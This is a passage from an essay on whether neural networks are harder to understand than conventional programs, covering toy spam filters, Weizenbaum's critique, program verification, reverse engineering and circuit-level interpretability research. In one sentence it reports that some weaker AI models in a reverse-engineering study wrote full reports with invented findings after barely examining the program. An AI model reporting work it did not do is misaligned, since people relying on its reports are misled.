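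Two hidden units are enough to get all four cases right, and they can do it in more than one way:

Counting network: h_1 = max(0, x_1 + x_2), h_2 = max(0, x_1 + x_2 − 1), z = 2·h_1 − 4·h_2 − 1

Comparing network: h_1 = max(0, x_1 − x_2), h_2 = max(0, x_2 − x_1), z = 2·h_1 + 2·h_2 − 1

Both networks give z = 1 for the two kinds of spam and z = −1 for the two kinds of genuine mail. They have the same structure, purpose and target function, so everything on the preprint's list is identical, but their algorithms differ. The counting network adds up how many of the words occur and cancels the alarm if the total exceeds one. The comparing network raises the alarm when either word occurs without the other.

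The difference would matter if someone later changed the software so that x_1 and x_2 counted how many times each word occurs. For an email that contains "password" twice and never mentions a ticket, the counting network would give z = −1 and let the email through, while the comparing network would give z = 3 and catch it. An engineer who knew only the structure, the purpose and the four correct answers could not have predicted which would happen.

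Anyone who does the sums can see which algorithm a network with nine weights uses. In this sense, Guest and colleagues are right that nothing mysterious happens when units combine. As networks grow, however, reading the weights stops being enough to identify the algorithm. The architecture of a single logistic regression determines its algorithm in advance, as it did for the linear spam filter in the previous section, but the architecture of a network with billions of weights determines very little about the algorithm it will use.

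Zakai makes a similar comparison with billiard balls. In one sense, a person who understands how two balls collide understands a table full of them. But physicists who already knew how single particles behave learned a good deal more from statistical mechanics, the theory of how large collections of particles behave.

The preprint also says that networks, as "turbo-charged statistical models", can provide only correlations. Zakai replies with theorems about what networks can compute. A large enough network with a hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function as closely as anyone likes, and a network that runs in a loop can compute whatever a laptop can, given enough size and time. Since a laptop can check proofs and play chess, a network is not, in principle, limited to correlations.

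This reply is weaker than it sounds, because theorems about what some network could do don't establish what training produces. Zakai acknowledges this, and calls it an open question whether training searches the whole space of algorithms. Zakai also gave a language model a scene from an imaginary fantasy novel about a man called Crevyzik, a name that surely appears nowhere in its training text, and the model summarised the scene correctly. This suggests that the model may handle names as an algebra student handles x, but nobody knows the details.

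Zakai's argument doesn't depend on this point, though. Even if a network only combined correlations, someone would still have to find out which ones it combined and how. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, considers "just statistics" a correct but misleading description of a language model, much as "just water" is correct for a river but gives almost no information about any particular one.

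### Whether only the data are unknown

The password example also counts against the claim that people fail to understand the data rather than the network. Its data consist of only four cases, and someone who fully understands them still doesn't know whether training will produce the counting network or the comparing one.

Zakai's own argument is about compression. The text used to train a language model is far larger than the model, so the model can't simply store it. Guest and colleagues accept this when they write of data "compressed or stored, lossily or losslessly", but there are many ways to compress data, and each is an algorithm. Zakai borrows an illustration from the writer Ted Chiang, who imagined a text file containing a million worked examples of arithmetic. The best way to shrink the file would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program,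 which could also answer sums that were never in the file.

A chess network might compress its training games much more crudely, judging a position only by adding up the values of each side's pieces. It would then score any two positions with the same pieces equally, however the pieces are arranged. This loses most of the information in the training games, but it lets the network evaluate positions that never occurred in them. Which positions the network misjudges depends on how it compresses the games as well as on what they contained.

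SQL is a misleading comparison for the same reason. Its designers documented it, it is separate from the data, and many people have used it on many databases. Zakai imagines a chess database that also runs a hidden search. When a user looks up a position that isn't stored, the database tries every move two levels deep, checks whether any lead to stored positions or to checkmate, and reports a result without mentioning the search. The user can't tell how much of an answer came from the records and how much from the search, or whether the search went two moves deep or three. A trained network is more like this database than like a library catalogue.

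Experiments on small networks provide some support. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a network's internal complexity can rise while it memorises its training examples and then fall just as it begins to answer new examples correctly. The training data stay the same throughout, but the way the network represents them seems to change.

The data view is partly right. Much of what a language model contains is arbitrary fact, and a person who wonders why the model associates balloons with clowns should look at the world rather than the weights. Tafani's point about statistics is also sound, but it concerns whether a network explains the data, not whether people can explain the network. Someone could know every step of a spam filter's algorithm without knowing why fraudsters write as they do, or the reverse.

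### Predicting and explaining

The double pendulum shows that people can understand a system whose behaviour they can't predict, so networks needn't be mysterious just because they surprise people. It doesn't show that people understand networks, though, because physicists know more than the pendulum's equations. They also know what each of the four numbers describing its state stands for. If the lower rod suddenly flips over, a physicist can work back through the motion and explain how the upper rod passed energy to it. In a large network, the corresponding numbers are the outputs of its hidden units, and nobody knows what many of them stand for.

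Networks also surprise people for a different reason than the pendulum does. People can't predict the pendulum for long because they can't measure its starting position exactly. They can read a network's input and every weight, so they can usually predict its output by running a copy, but they lack an explanation of that output.

Dean Ball draws the opposite conclusion from unpredictability. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he calls neural networks "emergent orders", the economist Friedrich Hayek's term for organised systems that no central organiser designed, such as markets. Ball thinks such systems are almost always inscrutable, and supports this with the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*. A process is computationally irreducible if even someone who knows its rules perfectly has to do as much work as the process itself to learn the outcome.

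Ball infers that networks may never be perfectly explainable, and warns politicians against laws that demand perfect explanations. The essay was partly a response to a US Senate document which suggested that opaque AI systems might be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how they work. Ball quotes Wolfram's view that people can trace all the steps of a trained network but shouldn't expect a "global human-level explanation" of them. Ball writes that if Wolfram is right, there is a trade-off between how powerful a network is and how well people can interpret it.

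Irreducibility, however, concerns the work needed to reach an output, and an explanation doesn't have to save that work. In a complicated position, the programmer of Zakai's chess engine may have no way to find out which move it will choose except to run the search. But if the engine then loses a rook to a trap that takes four moves to close, the programmer can explain the loss by pointing out that the engine looks only three moves ahead. From that explanation, the programmer can also predict that the engine will fall for other four-move traps, though not which move it will choose next.

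It is also unclear whether trained networks are irreducible. Ball offers an analogy with markets and evolution and cites Wolfram's judgement, but neither is a proof. Some parts of a network might have a short description while others do not. Ball expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, perhaps even very predictable, without being able to explain them fully, much like the employee who learned to guess which emails the spam filter would block.

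Gyges has a better argument for a limit, because it directly concerns explanation. A perfectly optimised system wastes nothing, so no account of what it does could be shorter than the system itself. If the system were also very large, nobody could take in a correct account of it. This may become true of some future networks, but present ones seem to have plenty of redundancy, judging by how much researchers could shrink the image classifiers that Lillicrap and Kording discuss.

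### Mystery as a sales pitch

Zakai agrees with Guest and colleagues that some company heads say "we don't understand our models" as advertising, and that some enthusiasts say it to suggest that the models might be conscious. Zakai objects to the step from ignorance to consciousness but not to the admission of ignorance, which can be true even if it also helps sales.

Investors who want fewer rules have a reason to call networks transparent, just as companies that want to sell something uncanny have a reason to call them mysterious, but neither motive is evidence about the networks. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, told the US president in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. It was arguing against people who cited the problem as a reason for safety guidelines. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone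 Dies* reports that researchers at leading AI companies who study the inner workings of models publicly rejected the claim.

The accusation of mysterianism is also too broad. The preprint defines a mysterian as someone who thinks that people *cannot* understand the mind. Ball comes fairly close to saying this about networks. But the definition doesn't fit someone who calls a network a black box that people can open with difficulty, and most researchers who study the insides of networks presumably expect to learn something.

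### How much depends on the word "understand"

Zakai thinks people disagree because they use "understanding" differently, and this seems right for much of the disagreement. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Anthropic researchers who say they understand a trained network's mathematics exactly, but not why those mathematical operations lead to the behaviour they see. Guest and colleagues could accept the statement about mathematics as written.

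The term "black box" is just as ambiguous. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) describes a talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany asked an audience which groups of experts fully understand modern AI. The answer was that nobody does, because AIs are black boxes. Henry objects that this confuses being unable to look inside with not yet fully understanding what one sees. Customers who reach a model over the internet can't look inside, but anyone who has its weights can. Henry's example of seeing without full understanding is a worm with 302 neurons. Scientists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

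Hill, in *Bigger than a Blackbox*, goes further and calls deep learning a "white box" whose workings people know exactly. Hill suggests that researchers find a dog classifier puzzling because they expect its units to stand for wet noses, ears and fur, though there is no reason why they should. People may not even know which features they use themselves, and might recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head. Earlier Western societies explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and nobody today would expect to find those four in a network. This is a good warning against forcing human concepts onto a network. But if a network's features match no human concept, its algorithm will be harder to state, so Hill's argument helps explain why networks are hard to understand and doesn't show that people already understand them.

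However the words are defined, knowing a network's structure, purpose and target function isn't enough to identify which algorithm it uses, as the two password filters show. Guest's own earlier work fits this conclusion. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) examined how scientists reason from a model's performance to claims about which algorithm it carries out. They wouldn't need such reasoning if knowing the design were enough to identify the algorithm.

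The opposite inference, that people can't understand a large network because nobody could write its weights by hand, is no better. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay on interpreting networks, complains that "can't author" has quietly turned into "can't understand". People may still be able to work out what the weights do. How far they have got is an empirical question on which specialists disagree. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported that Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire considers most of a network's neurons readable, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this.

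## The case that large conventional programs are just as hard to understand

Long before today's neural networks existed, people complained that nobody understood computer programs. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to "incomprehensible programs", by which he meant large systems written by teams of programmers. According to an essay in Eurozine that quotes the chapter at length, Weizenbaum made almost every argument that critics now make about machine learning. If the complaint was right in 1976, trained networks may only be the latest programs that nobody understands.

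### Programs that outlast their programmers

Weizenbaum (1972) had already made the main argument in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*. Teams spend years building a gigantic system, and by the time it comes into use, most of the original programmers have left or moved on to other work. From then on, no single person or small team understands how it works inside. Weizenbaum concluded that organisations make decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly, and that they can't change those rules because any substantial change made without understanding the system will probably break it. He was thinking of the Pentagon's war games and of the systems that selected targets in Vietnam, but he believed that some compilers and operating systems had reached the same state.

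Der Spiegel (1987) interviewed Weizenbaum alongside Klaus Haefner, a German computer scientist who was much more hopeful about computers. The interviewer remarked that programmers often can't check the complicated operations of their own programs, and treat them as black boxes by trying inputs and seeing what comes out. Haefner agreed. He regretted that people kept building systems too complicated to understand, and said that a computer that calculates unpredictably is dangerous. According to Eurozine, Weizenbaum told another magazine the same year that no individual can fully grasp any large system, because the history that produced it is no longer available. His example was Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about 10,000 lines of code, which is about a fifth as long as the average iPhone app of 2013.

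The written spam filter can show how a program's history makes it hard to understand. Suppose an engineer adds all the company's suppliers to the address book so that their invoices stop landing in the junk folder. Two years later, another engineer needs the filter to run faster and makes it skip the attachment check for any sender in the address book. Each change takes a few lines and works as intended, and its author could explain it. Together, they let through any attachment from any supplier, even if a criminal has taken over the supplier's email account. Neither engineer chose this, and the first may have left the company before the second change was made. After 200 such changes, nobody will check all 19,900 pairs that might interact.

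Large programs also have many programmers and use code from elsewhere. A Eurozine essay quotes a 1967 text in which the AI researcher Marvin Minsky predicted that several people would work on one program from separate terminals, and that none of them would understand all of it. Minsky's reply to the saying that a computer only does what its programmer told it to do was, "There isn't any one programmer." The essay adds that even a simple program now relies on other people's libraries, which contain more code than the program itself.

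Weizenbaum made an exception for large programs that rest on an explicit theory. One was Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Someone who rejects one of Mathlab's answers must either have found a bug or disagree with a mathematical theory, which they can look up. The programs he called incomprehensible were "enormous patchworks" of techniques that people had strung together until they worked. The philosopher Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, went further and blamed slovenly programming for the incomprehensibility that Weizenbaum describes. That seems harsh, since neither engineer in the spam example was slovenly. But Cherniak's explanation does suggest that the trouble comes more from how people maintain a program than from the nature of programs.

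Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 and its operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1987) that software is also difficult by nature. Programmers merge similar parts of a program into one, so a larger program contains more *different* parts, whereas a larger building may just have more of the same floors. Much of the complexity is also arbitrary, he wrote, because programs have to fit institutions and other systems that different people designed. He thought it was hard even to list all the states a program can be in, let alone understand them, and said there is so much to learn that staff turnover is a disaster.

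Brooks concluded that people should grow software instead of building it, and cited the brain as a model. He had a much more controlled process in mind than Olah, who later remarked that AI systems are grown more than they are built. In Brooks's process, programmers first write a skeleton that runs but only calls empty subprograms. They then fill in the subprograms bit by bit, so they always have a working system and can easily undo a step. A programmer writes each addition and knows what it is for. The blog post *Growing Software* contrasts this with selective breeding, which is closer to training a network.

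### Counting paths

The difficulty of listing a program's states can be put in numbers. Suppose a program asks 50 yes-or-no questions about an email and does something different depending on each answer. Programmers call each question a branch, and one complete sequence of answers a path. If the questions are independent, so that every combination of answers can occur, each question doubles the number of paths:

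2 × 2 × … × 2 (50 times) = 2^50 = 1,125,899,906,842,624

This is about 1.1 quadrillion paths. A computer that tested a million paths a second would take roughly 36 years to test them all, and more than 36,000 years if there were ten more questions.

Symons and Horner (2016) argue in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents* that nobody can know how errors are distributed in any but the smallest programs. Scientists would normally estimate the distribution of errors in their software from a sample of tests. Symons and Horner object that statistical methods work only if the errors follow a probability distribution, and a sample can't establish that they do, because it may miss a part of the program that behaves quite differently. The only other known method is to test every path, which would take too long. They assume one branch for every ten lines of code, so a program of 1,000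 lines has 100 branches and about 10^30 paths. At one test a second, trying them all would take about ten trillion times the age of the universe.

Their objection to sampling is too strong. Suppose the company draws 3,000 emails at random from the mail it receives, and the filter handles all of them correctly. If the filter's true error rate on that mail were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the chance of this result would be below 5%, however many paths the program has. Cherniak identifies a more serious difficulty, which is deciding which inputs matter and how to sample them. The result may not hold for next year's mail, and it doesn't show how the filter would handle an email that an attacker has designed to get through. Knowing the error rate also doesn't explain why the filter makes any particular error.

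The count can be far too high because branches are usually correlated. Suppose the 50 questions are whether the email is larger than 1 megabyte, larger than 2 megabytes, and so on up to 50. Any email larger than 30 megabytes is also larger than 29, so only 51 of the 1.1 quadrillion combinations can occur.

Similar counts for neural networks can be misleading for the same reason. A hidden unit like those in the trained filter is either on, with a positive output, or off, with an output of zero. Fifty units therefore have 2^50 conceivable on-off patterns. But suppose they form a single layer and receive only two inputs. Every input is then a point on a plane, and each unit divides the plane with a straight line, on one side of which it is on. The first line makes two regions. The second crosses the first at most once, so it passes through at most two regions and splits each in two. In general,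 line number k crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines and adds at most k regions. Fifty lines therefore make at most

1 + (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,276 regions.

Each region has one on-off pattern, so at most 1,276 patterns can occur. The limit is this low because there are only two inputs. With 50 or more inputs that can vary independently, all 2^50 patterns may be possible.

Even a correct count of paths doesn't measure how hard a program is to understand. The written spam filter has 40 rules, so it may have as many as 2^40 paths, or about 1.1 trillion, yet a new employee could understand it in an hour. Each rule adds or subtracts its points regardless of the others, so the employee has to learn only the 40 rules. A program with the same number of branches would be much harder to follow if each rule changed what the later ones did. The number of paths shows how long exhaustive testing would take,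 but how hard a program or network is to understand depends more on how its rules or units interact.

### How long developers spend understanding code

Researchers have tried to measure how much of their working time programmers spend understanding code. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) describes a field study of 78 professionals at two Chinese IT companies, who spent about 58% of their time on it. It also describes a study that put the figure at 70%, against 5% for editing, though that study counted time when the mouse was drifting as understanding. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) found a median of 50% across 34 program changes, with wide variation, and noted that hard data are scarce. Among the developers interviewed for *GazePrinter* (2026), two had spent months getting to know a new codebase, and another reported needing a year.

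These figures are rough, partly because researchers hardly agree on how to measure comprehension, as *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026) points out. They show that software takes developers a lot of time to understand, but not that it is as hard to understand as a trained network, because none of the studies asked anyone to work on one. If anything, the figures suggest that software is easier to understand. Developers presumably spend half their time reading code because it helps them change the program correctly, and hardly anyone would spend that much time reading a network's weights.

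### Code that AI wrote

Weizenbaum's programs became incomprehensible after their authors left. When an AI system writes the code, no one may ever have understood it. Several recent experiments have tested how well people understand code they produced with AI.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, studied 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant solved one small Java task alone and another with a chatbot. The experimenters didn't tell them that a comprehension test would follow, so that they wouldn't study the code unusually closely. They then planted faults in both pieces of code, for example by changing a plus to a minus or making a count off by one, and asked the participant to find them. On average, participants were 20% faster with the code they had written alone and found 11% more of the faults.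 Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Only 36% of participants said they understood their own code better. Each task involved only a short piece of code, such as an invoice calculation, so the difference might be larger or smaller in a real system.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. With GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, the students worked faster and their code passed more tests, but they did no better on questions about how the application worked. They had all done a first task without Copilot, so they already knew the application a little, which should have raised their scores with Copilot. After writing something, students with higher scores went back to look at the code 4.7 times as often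 as the others. The sample is too small to show whether this habit caused the better understanding.

Other results are mixed. In an experiment described by Oertel and colleagues, 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent, which does more of the work unprompted, scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. But in an experiment with 21 people, there was no major difference in comprehension between those who had AI help and those who didn't.

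People who accept AI-written code without reading it are in much the same position as the engineer with the trained filter. They know what the program is for and that it passed some tests, but they don't know its algorithm. They can find out by reading the code, though. Participants in the first experiment found planted faults by reading code written by a chatbot, whereas nobody could find a weight with the wrong sign by reading the trained filter's 4,017 weights.

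Some people can't use this advantage. *Growing Software* quotes a report on Enrichlead, a startup whose founder boasted that an AI tool had written all of its code. Within days of the launch, it turned out that anyone could use the paid features or alter the data. The founder tried to fix the code with the same tool, failed, and shut the project down. The report calls the flaws "newbie-level", so an experienced programmer who read the code would probably have noticed them.

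### Understanding one module at a time

Matt Welsh had written that nobody understands how large AI models work. In *The End Is Not Clear*, a 2023 exchange between the two, W. B. Langdon replied that no person or team understands existing large software systems either, some of which exceed a billion lines. Welsh answered that people can inspect and understand source code, by hand or with automated tools, unless somebody has deliberately obscured it, while a large AI model is "essentially just a bunch of floating point numbers". They may both be right, because Langdon was describing what people understand now, while Welsh was describing what they could find out.

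Welsh's reply is plausible because programmers can study a large program one module at a time, relying on what the other modules are supposed to do. A thousand people can together understand a program this way, even if none of them understands all of it.

This depends on modules doing what they are supposed to do, and in poorly maintained systems they often don't. In the spam example, the address-book module still returns yes or no after the suppliers have been added, but "yes" no longer means that the recipient knows the sender. An engineer who relies on the old meaning will misread every rule that uses the module. The problem is worse when many modules change the same stored data, because an engineer then has to read all of them to understand any one. Such a system is about as hard to understand as Langdon suggests.

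### Tracing a fault and repairing it

The alarm software that failed during the blackout of August 2003 is a difficult test of Soares's claim that engineers can usually trace a fault in conventional software. The blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In Ohio, the control-room alarms at the power company FirstEnergy had stopped working without warning, so the operators didn't realise how serious the situation was.

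Kevin Poulsen reported for SecurityFocus in 2004 that it took about eight weeks to find the cause. Two processes had accessed the same data at the same moment and corrupted it, which sent the alarm program into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of a few milliseconds, and the software had run for more than three million hours without it. The engineers reproduced it by adding delays to the code while they fed it alarms. Reading the code line by line might never have revealed the fault, because it depended on timing, which can also vary with the hardware.

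So a fault in ordinary code can be extremely hard to find. But once the engineers found it, they could say exactly what had gone wrong and which part of the program to change. The equivalent for a network would be knowing which computation produced a bad answer and how to correct it without affecting other answers.

Engineers may be able to trace a fault in a badly kept system given enough weeks, but repairing it is riskier. Cherniak notes that corrections tend to contain significantly more errors than the original code. For example, restoring the attachment check for everyone in the address book may slow the filter so much that mail stops arriving, which was why somebody removed the check. This is what Weizenbaum meant when he said that such systems become immune to change.

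### Proving a program correct

People have proved mathematically that some programs meet their specifications. In the 1980s, this was a weak reply to the argument that large programs are hard to understand. Cherniak cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who said that all the programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long.

Programmers have since proved larger programs correct. In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France wrote CompCert, a C compiler, and proved that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code specifies. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported testing CompCert on randomly generated programs for about six years of processor time. They found no wrong translations in the parts the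 proof covered, but they did find some in the other compilers they tested.

A proof can cover every path without going through them one by one. Suppose each of the 50 branches either adds 1 to a counter or leaves it alone. The counter starts at 0 and no branch adds more than 1, so it can never exceed 50 on any of the 1.1 quadrillion paths.

In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, Symons and Horner (2019) argue that no method works for all software, though a method can still work for one particular program. They consider proofs, and accept that researchers have proved some small programs correct. But they mainly discuss model checking, in which software automatically explores a model of the states a program can reach, and the number of states soon becomes unmanageable. The proofs for seL4 and CompCert work differently, because people constructed the arguments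 and a computer checked each step. Symons and Horner also object that the checking software itself needs checking, and so on without end. This is a fair objection, though the essential part of a proof checker can be small enough for people to read carefully.

A more serious limitation, which Brooks pointed out, is that a proof establishes only that a program meets its specification, and writing the specification is the hardest part. Nobody can prove that either spam filter recognises spam, because nobody can define spam precisely enough. Proofs also help little with badly maintained systems, since nobody can state what hundreds of accumulated exceptions are supposed to do together. The seL4 team could complete its proof partly because it had designed the kernel with a proof in mind.

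People can sometimes come to understand a badly kept system through patient study. Eurozine describes Scotland's largest telescope, which is over fifty years old and has changed many times. Only scattered fragments of documentation exist, and the telescope largely depends on Roger Stapleton, a retired computer scientist who has learned in his spare time how each historical layer of its technology works.

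## How much can be recovered from networks and from programs without source code

Many people who need to understand a program never see its source code. Someone analysing a computer virus, for example, usually has only the compiled file that the processor runs. It is fairer to compare a trained network with a compiled file than with source code, because both contain the complete mechanism but no explanation of it.

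### What a stripped program still contains

Compilers can leave function names in a compiled file, which helps programmers find bugs. Software companies often remove these names before releasing a program, and programmers call the result a stripped binary.

Suppose a spammer steals the company's written filter in this form. The spammer would probably start with a decompiler, which translates machine instructions back into something like source code. According to *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026), the most common choices are Ghidra and IDA Pro. The rule about the address book might come out like this:

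`if (FUN_00401a30(local_48) != 0) { local_4c = local_4c - 4; }`

*LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026) describes decompiled code as functionally correct but difficult to read. The engineer's names and comments are gone. A reader can learn from a replacement name such as `local_48` where the program stores a value, but not what the value means.

The spammer can still recover a lot from the file. Its instructions are discrete, and the processor's manual defines each one. The file divides into functions, and the spammer can see which functions call which. Compilers translate loops and other common constructions in recurring ways, so an experienced reader recognises them, along with standard library routines. The file also has to contain any text the filter searches for. If the phrase "wire transfer" sits next to an instruction that adds 3 to `local_4c`,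 and dozens of similar fragments change the same value, then `local_4c` is evidently a score. `FUN_00401a30` must then be a test that makes a message less suspicious, and the spammer can open it and find that it looks up an address in a list. Each discovery makes the next one easier. Some programmers, especially virus writers, scramble their code to prevent this kind of analysis.

If the spammer steals the trained filter instead, the decompiler works just as well on its dozen lines of arithmetic. The spammer learns that the program looks for 500 words, which are also in the file, and multiplies the results by a block of numbers. But the spammer sees the same 4,017 weights as the engineer who trained them. The weights never had names to remove, and knowing how compilers work doesn't help to interpret them, because no compiler produced them.

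Stripped programs are also a good test of Wentworth's view that labels only make people feel they understand a system. If people can work out what a program does without its labels, then understanding it does not depend on them.

### How people and AI systems reverse-engineer programs

People can work out what a program does without its source code, at least for small programs, and AI systems now do it too. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models two compiled programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. The first, Secrets, stores encrypted files. Analysts had to discover that a flaw in how it handles file paths exposes data about the administrator, and that a weak method of making keys then lets an intruder decrypt the administrator's file. The second, RPC, uses its own communication protocol and creates passwords from the time of day,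 which makes them guessable. People and models could read the code in IDA Pro but not run it. Each written report earned up to seven points for what its author had understood.

The ten best people averaged 6.7 points on RPC and 5.5 on Secrets, while the ten weakest averaged 1.7 and 0.7. The three best models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, scored between 6.6 and 6.8 on RPC and between 6.0 and 6.2 on Secrets. They needed about 11 minutes per program, while the best people needed 75 minutes for RPC and 47 for Secrets. Weaker models did much worse. Two scored zero on every attempt at RPC, and some models wrote a full report with invented findings after hardly looking at the program.

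Doria and colleagues also tested the models with the original source code in place of the decompiler's version. The average score over all nine models rose by only 0.8 points on RPC and 0.6 on Secrets, and the leading commercial models as a group did not change significantly. The best models had little room to improve on RPC, but they could have gained almost a point on Secrets. So on programs of this size, the best AI systems lose little by having no source code.

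Decompilation itself seems to matter more. The models' average on RPC rose by 2.1 points when they received the whole program at once, decompiled by IDA Pro. Giving them the program as a plain list of machine instructions brought no significant gain. Both versions describe the same computation, but the decompiled one shows loops, conditions and variables. Nobody has a tool that recovers comparable structure from an arbitrary file of weights.

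People followed the calls from one function to the next and kept rereading code, while the successful models jumped around the program, collected a great deal of code and rarely returned to any of it. The models' strategy is limited by how much text a model can take in at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that, depending on the type, between 2% and 39% were too long for a model that can read a million tokens (words or pieces of words). The difficulties Weizenbaum described would also remain. For example, a decompiler cannot recover the reason a program has two exceptions that seem to contradict each other.

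AI systems can also make a program easier to read but less accurate. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* reports that, without a good measure of improvement, AI systems lose focus over long tasks and subtly change what the code does. But an engineer can check a rewritten function by running it and the original and comparing the results.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

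A reverse engineer who opens a stripped program already knows that programs contain loops, functions and variables. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what general-purpose methods can reveal without such knowledge. They applied the standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 that engineers understand completely. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors, record the activity of each one and switch off any of them. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", but observed only how the games started up because the simulator was slow.

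Neuroscientists often learn about a brain region by studying patients or animals in which it is damaged. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors the damage made no difference, for 1,560 it stopped all three games, and for 186 it stopped only one. Those 186 belong to general-purpose parts, such as adders, that the start of one game happened to need and the others did not. An investigator who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

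Neuroscientists also look for cells that respond to a particular stimulus. Jonas and Kording looked for transistors that did the same, and found a few whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but they knew that none of the five they examined was directly related to brightness. They also searched the chip's activity for a few underlying patterns, and some of these matched the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Knowing that these signals exist doesn't explain how the chip processes information. A method for detecting influence between regions of the chip found some true connections and missed others.

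None of these methods revealed the cycle that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic.

Researchers use very similar methods on neural networks. They switch off units to see which abilities disappear, collect the inputs that activate a unit most, and search the activity of many units for underlying patterns. The chip experiment suggests that a unit may not be a dog detector even if it responds to dogs and removing it makes the network worse at recognizing them. It also suggests that a network may have an orderly design even if these methods fail to find it, as happened with the chip.

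The experiment doesn't show that the methods are useless. Jonas and Kording say their results would have meant more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, or if they had known it contained adders and could have looked for them. People who study networks can choose inputs that require one ability at a time, but they usually don't know what the equivalent of an adder would be.

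### What researchers have recovered from large networks

Mechanistic interpretability researchers often look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that they claim each carry out one identifiable computation. This is hard partly because a unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so it has no single meaning.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to get around this obstacle by studying a substitute for an 18-layer language model. They replaced some parts of each layer with a component trained to imitate them. The component has many units, but only a few are active at a time, which makes it easier to tell what each one responds to. For a given prompt, the researchers could then draw a graph of which units influenced which others and, through them, the model's next word.

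The largest substitute's most probable next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts, so a graph of the substitute may describe steps that the original doesn't take. The method also holds fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier words a language model uses. It can show what information moved from one word to another, but not why attention selected the earlier word. Each graph covers only one prompt. Researchers at OpenAI who reviewed the method wrote that the connections between units are too noisy to give clean circuits for the whole model.

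In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the most extreme models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A unit with few connections has fewer ways to mix unrelated computations. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

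The researchers chose three tasks because they looked simple, and worked out the algorithm for each by hand in roughly a day. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another registers whether it was single or double, and an attention step copies this information to the end of the text.

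Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding text, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. A programmer would have counted the brackets instead. With averaging, the same number of brackets gives a lower result in a longer text. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, but two in 40 give 0.05, the same as one in 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close very long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

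This is very close to what a reverse engineer gets from a stripped program, which is an algorithm that predicts behavior on untried inputs. But it covers only a few narrow tasks in models designed to be readable. Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that even single weights often have an identifiable role in these models, but not in ordinary ones.

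*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), an ambitious paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, breaks up the weights of an ordinary language model with 67 million weights. A layer's weights form a table of numbers, and the researchers expressed each table as a sum of many simpler tables. They also trained a second network to predict which of these pieces the model needs for each token of text. The model should work without the other pieces, so the training procedure switched them off in random combinations and in combinations that a search had picked to do the most damage. It adjusted the pieces so that this changed the output as little as possible.

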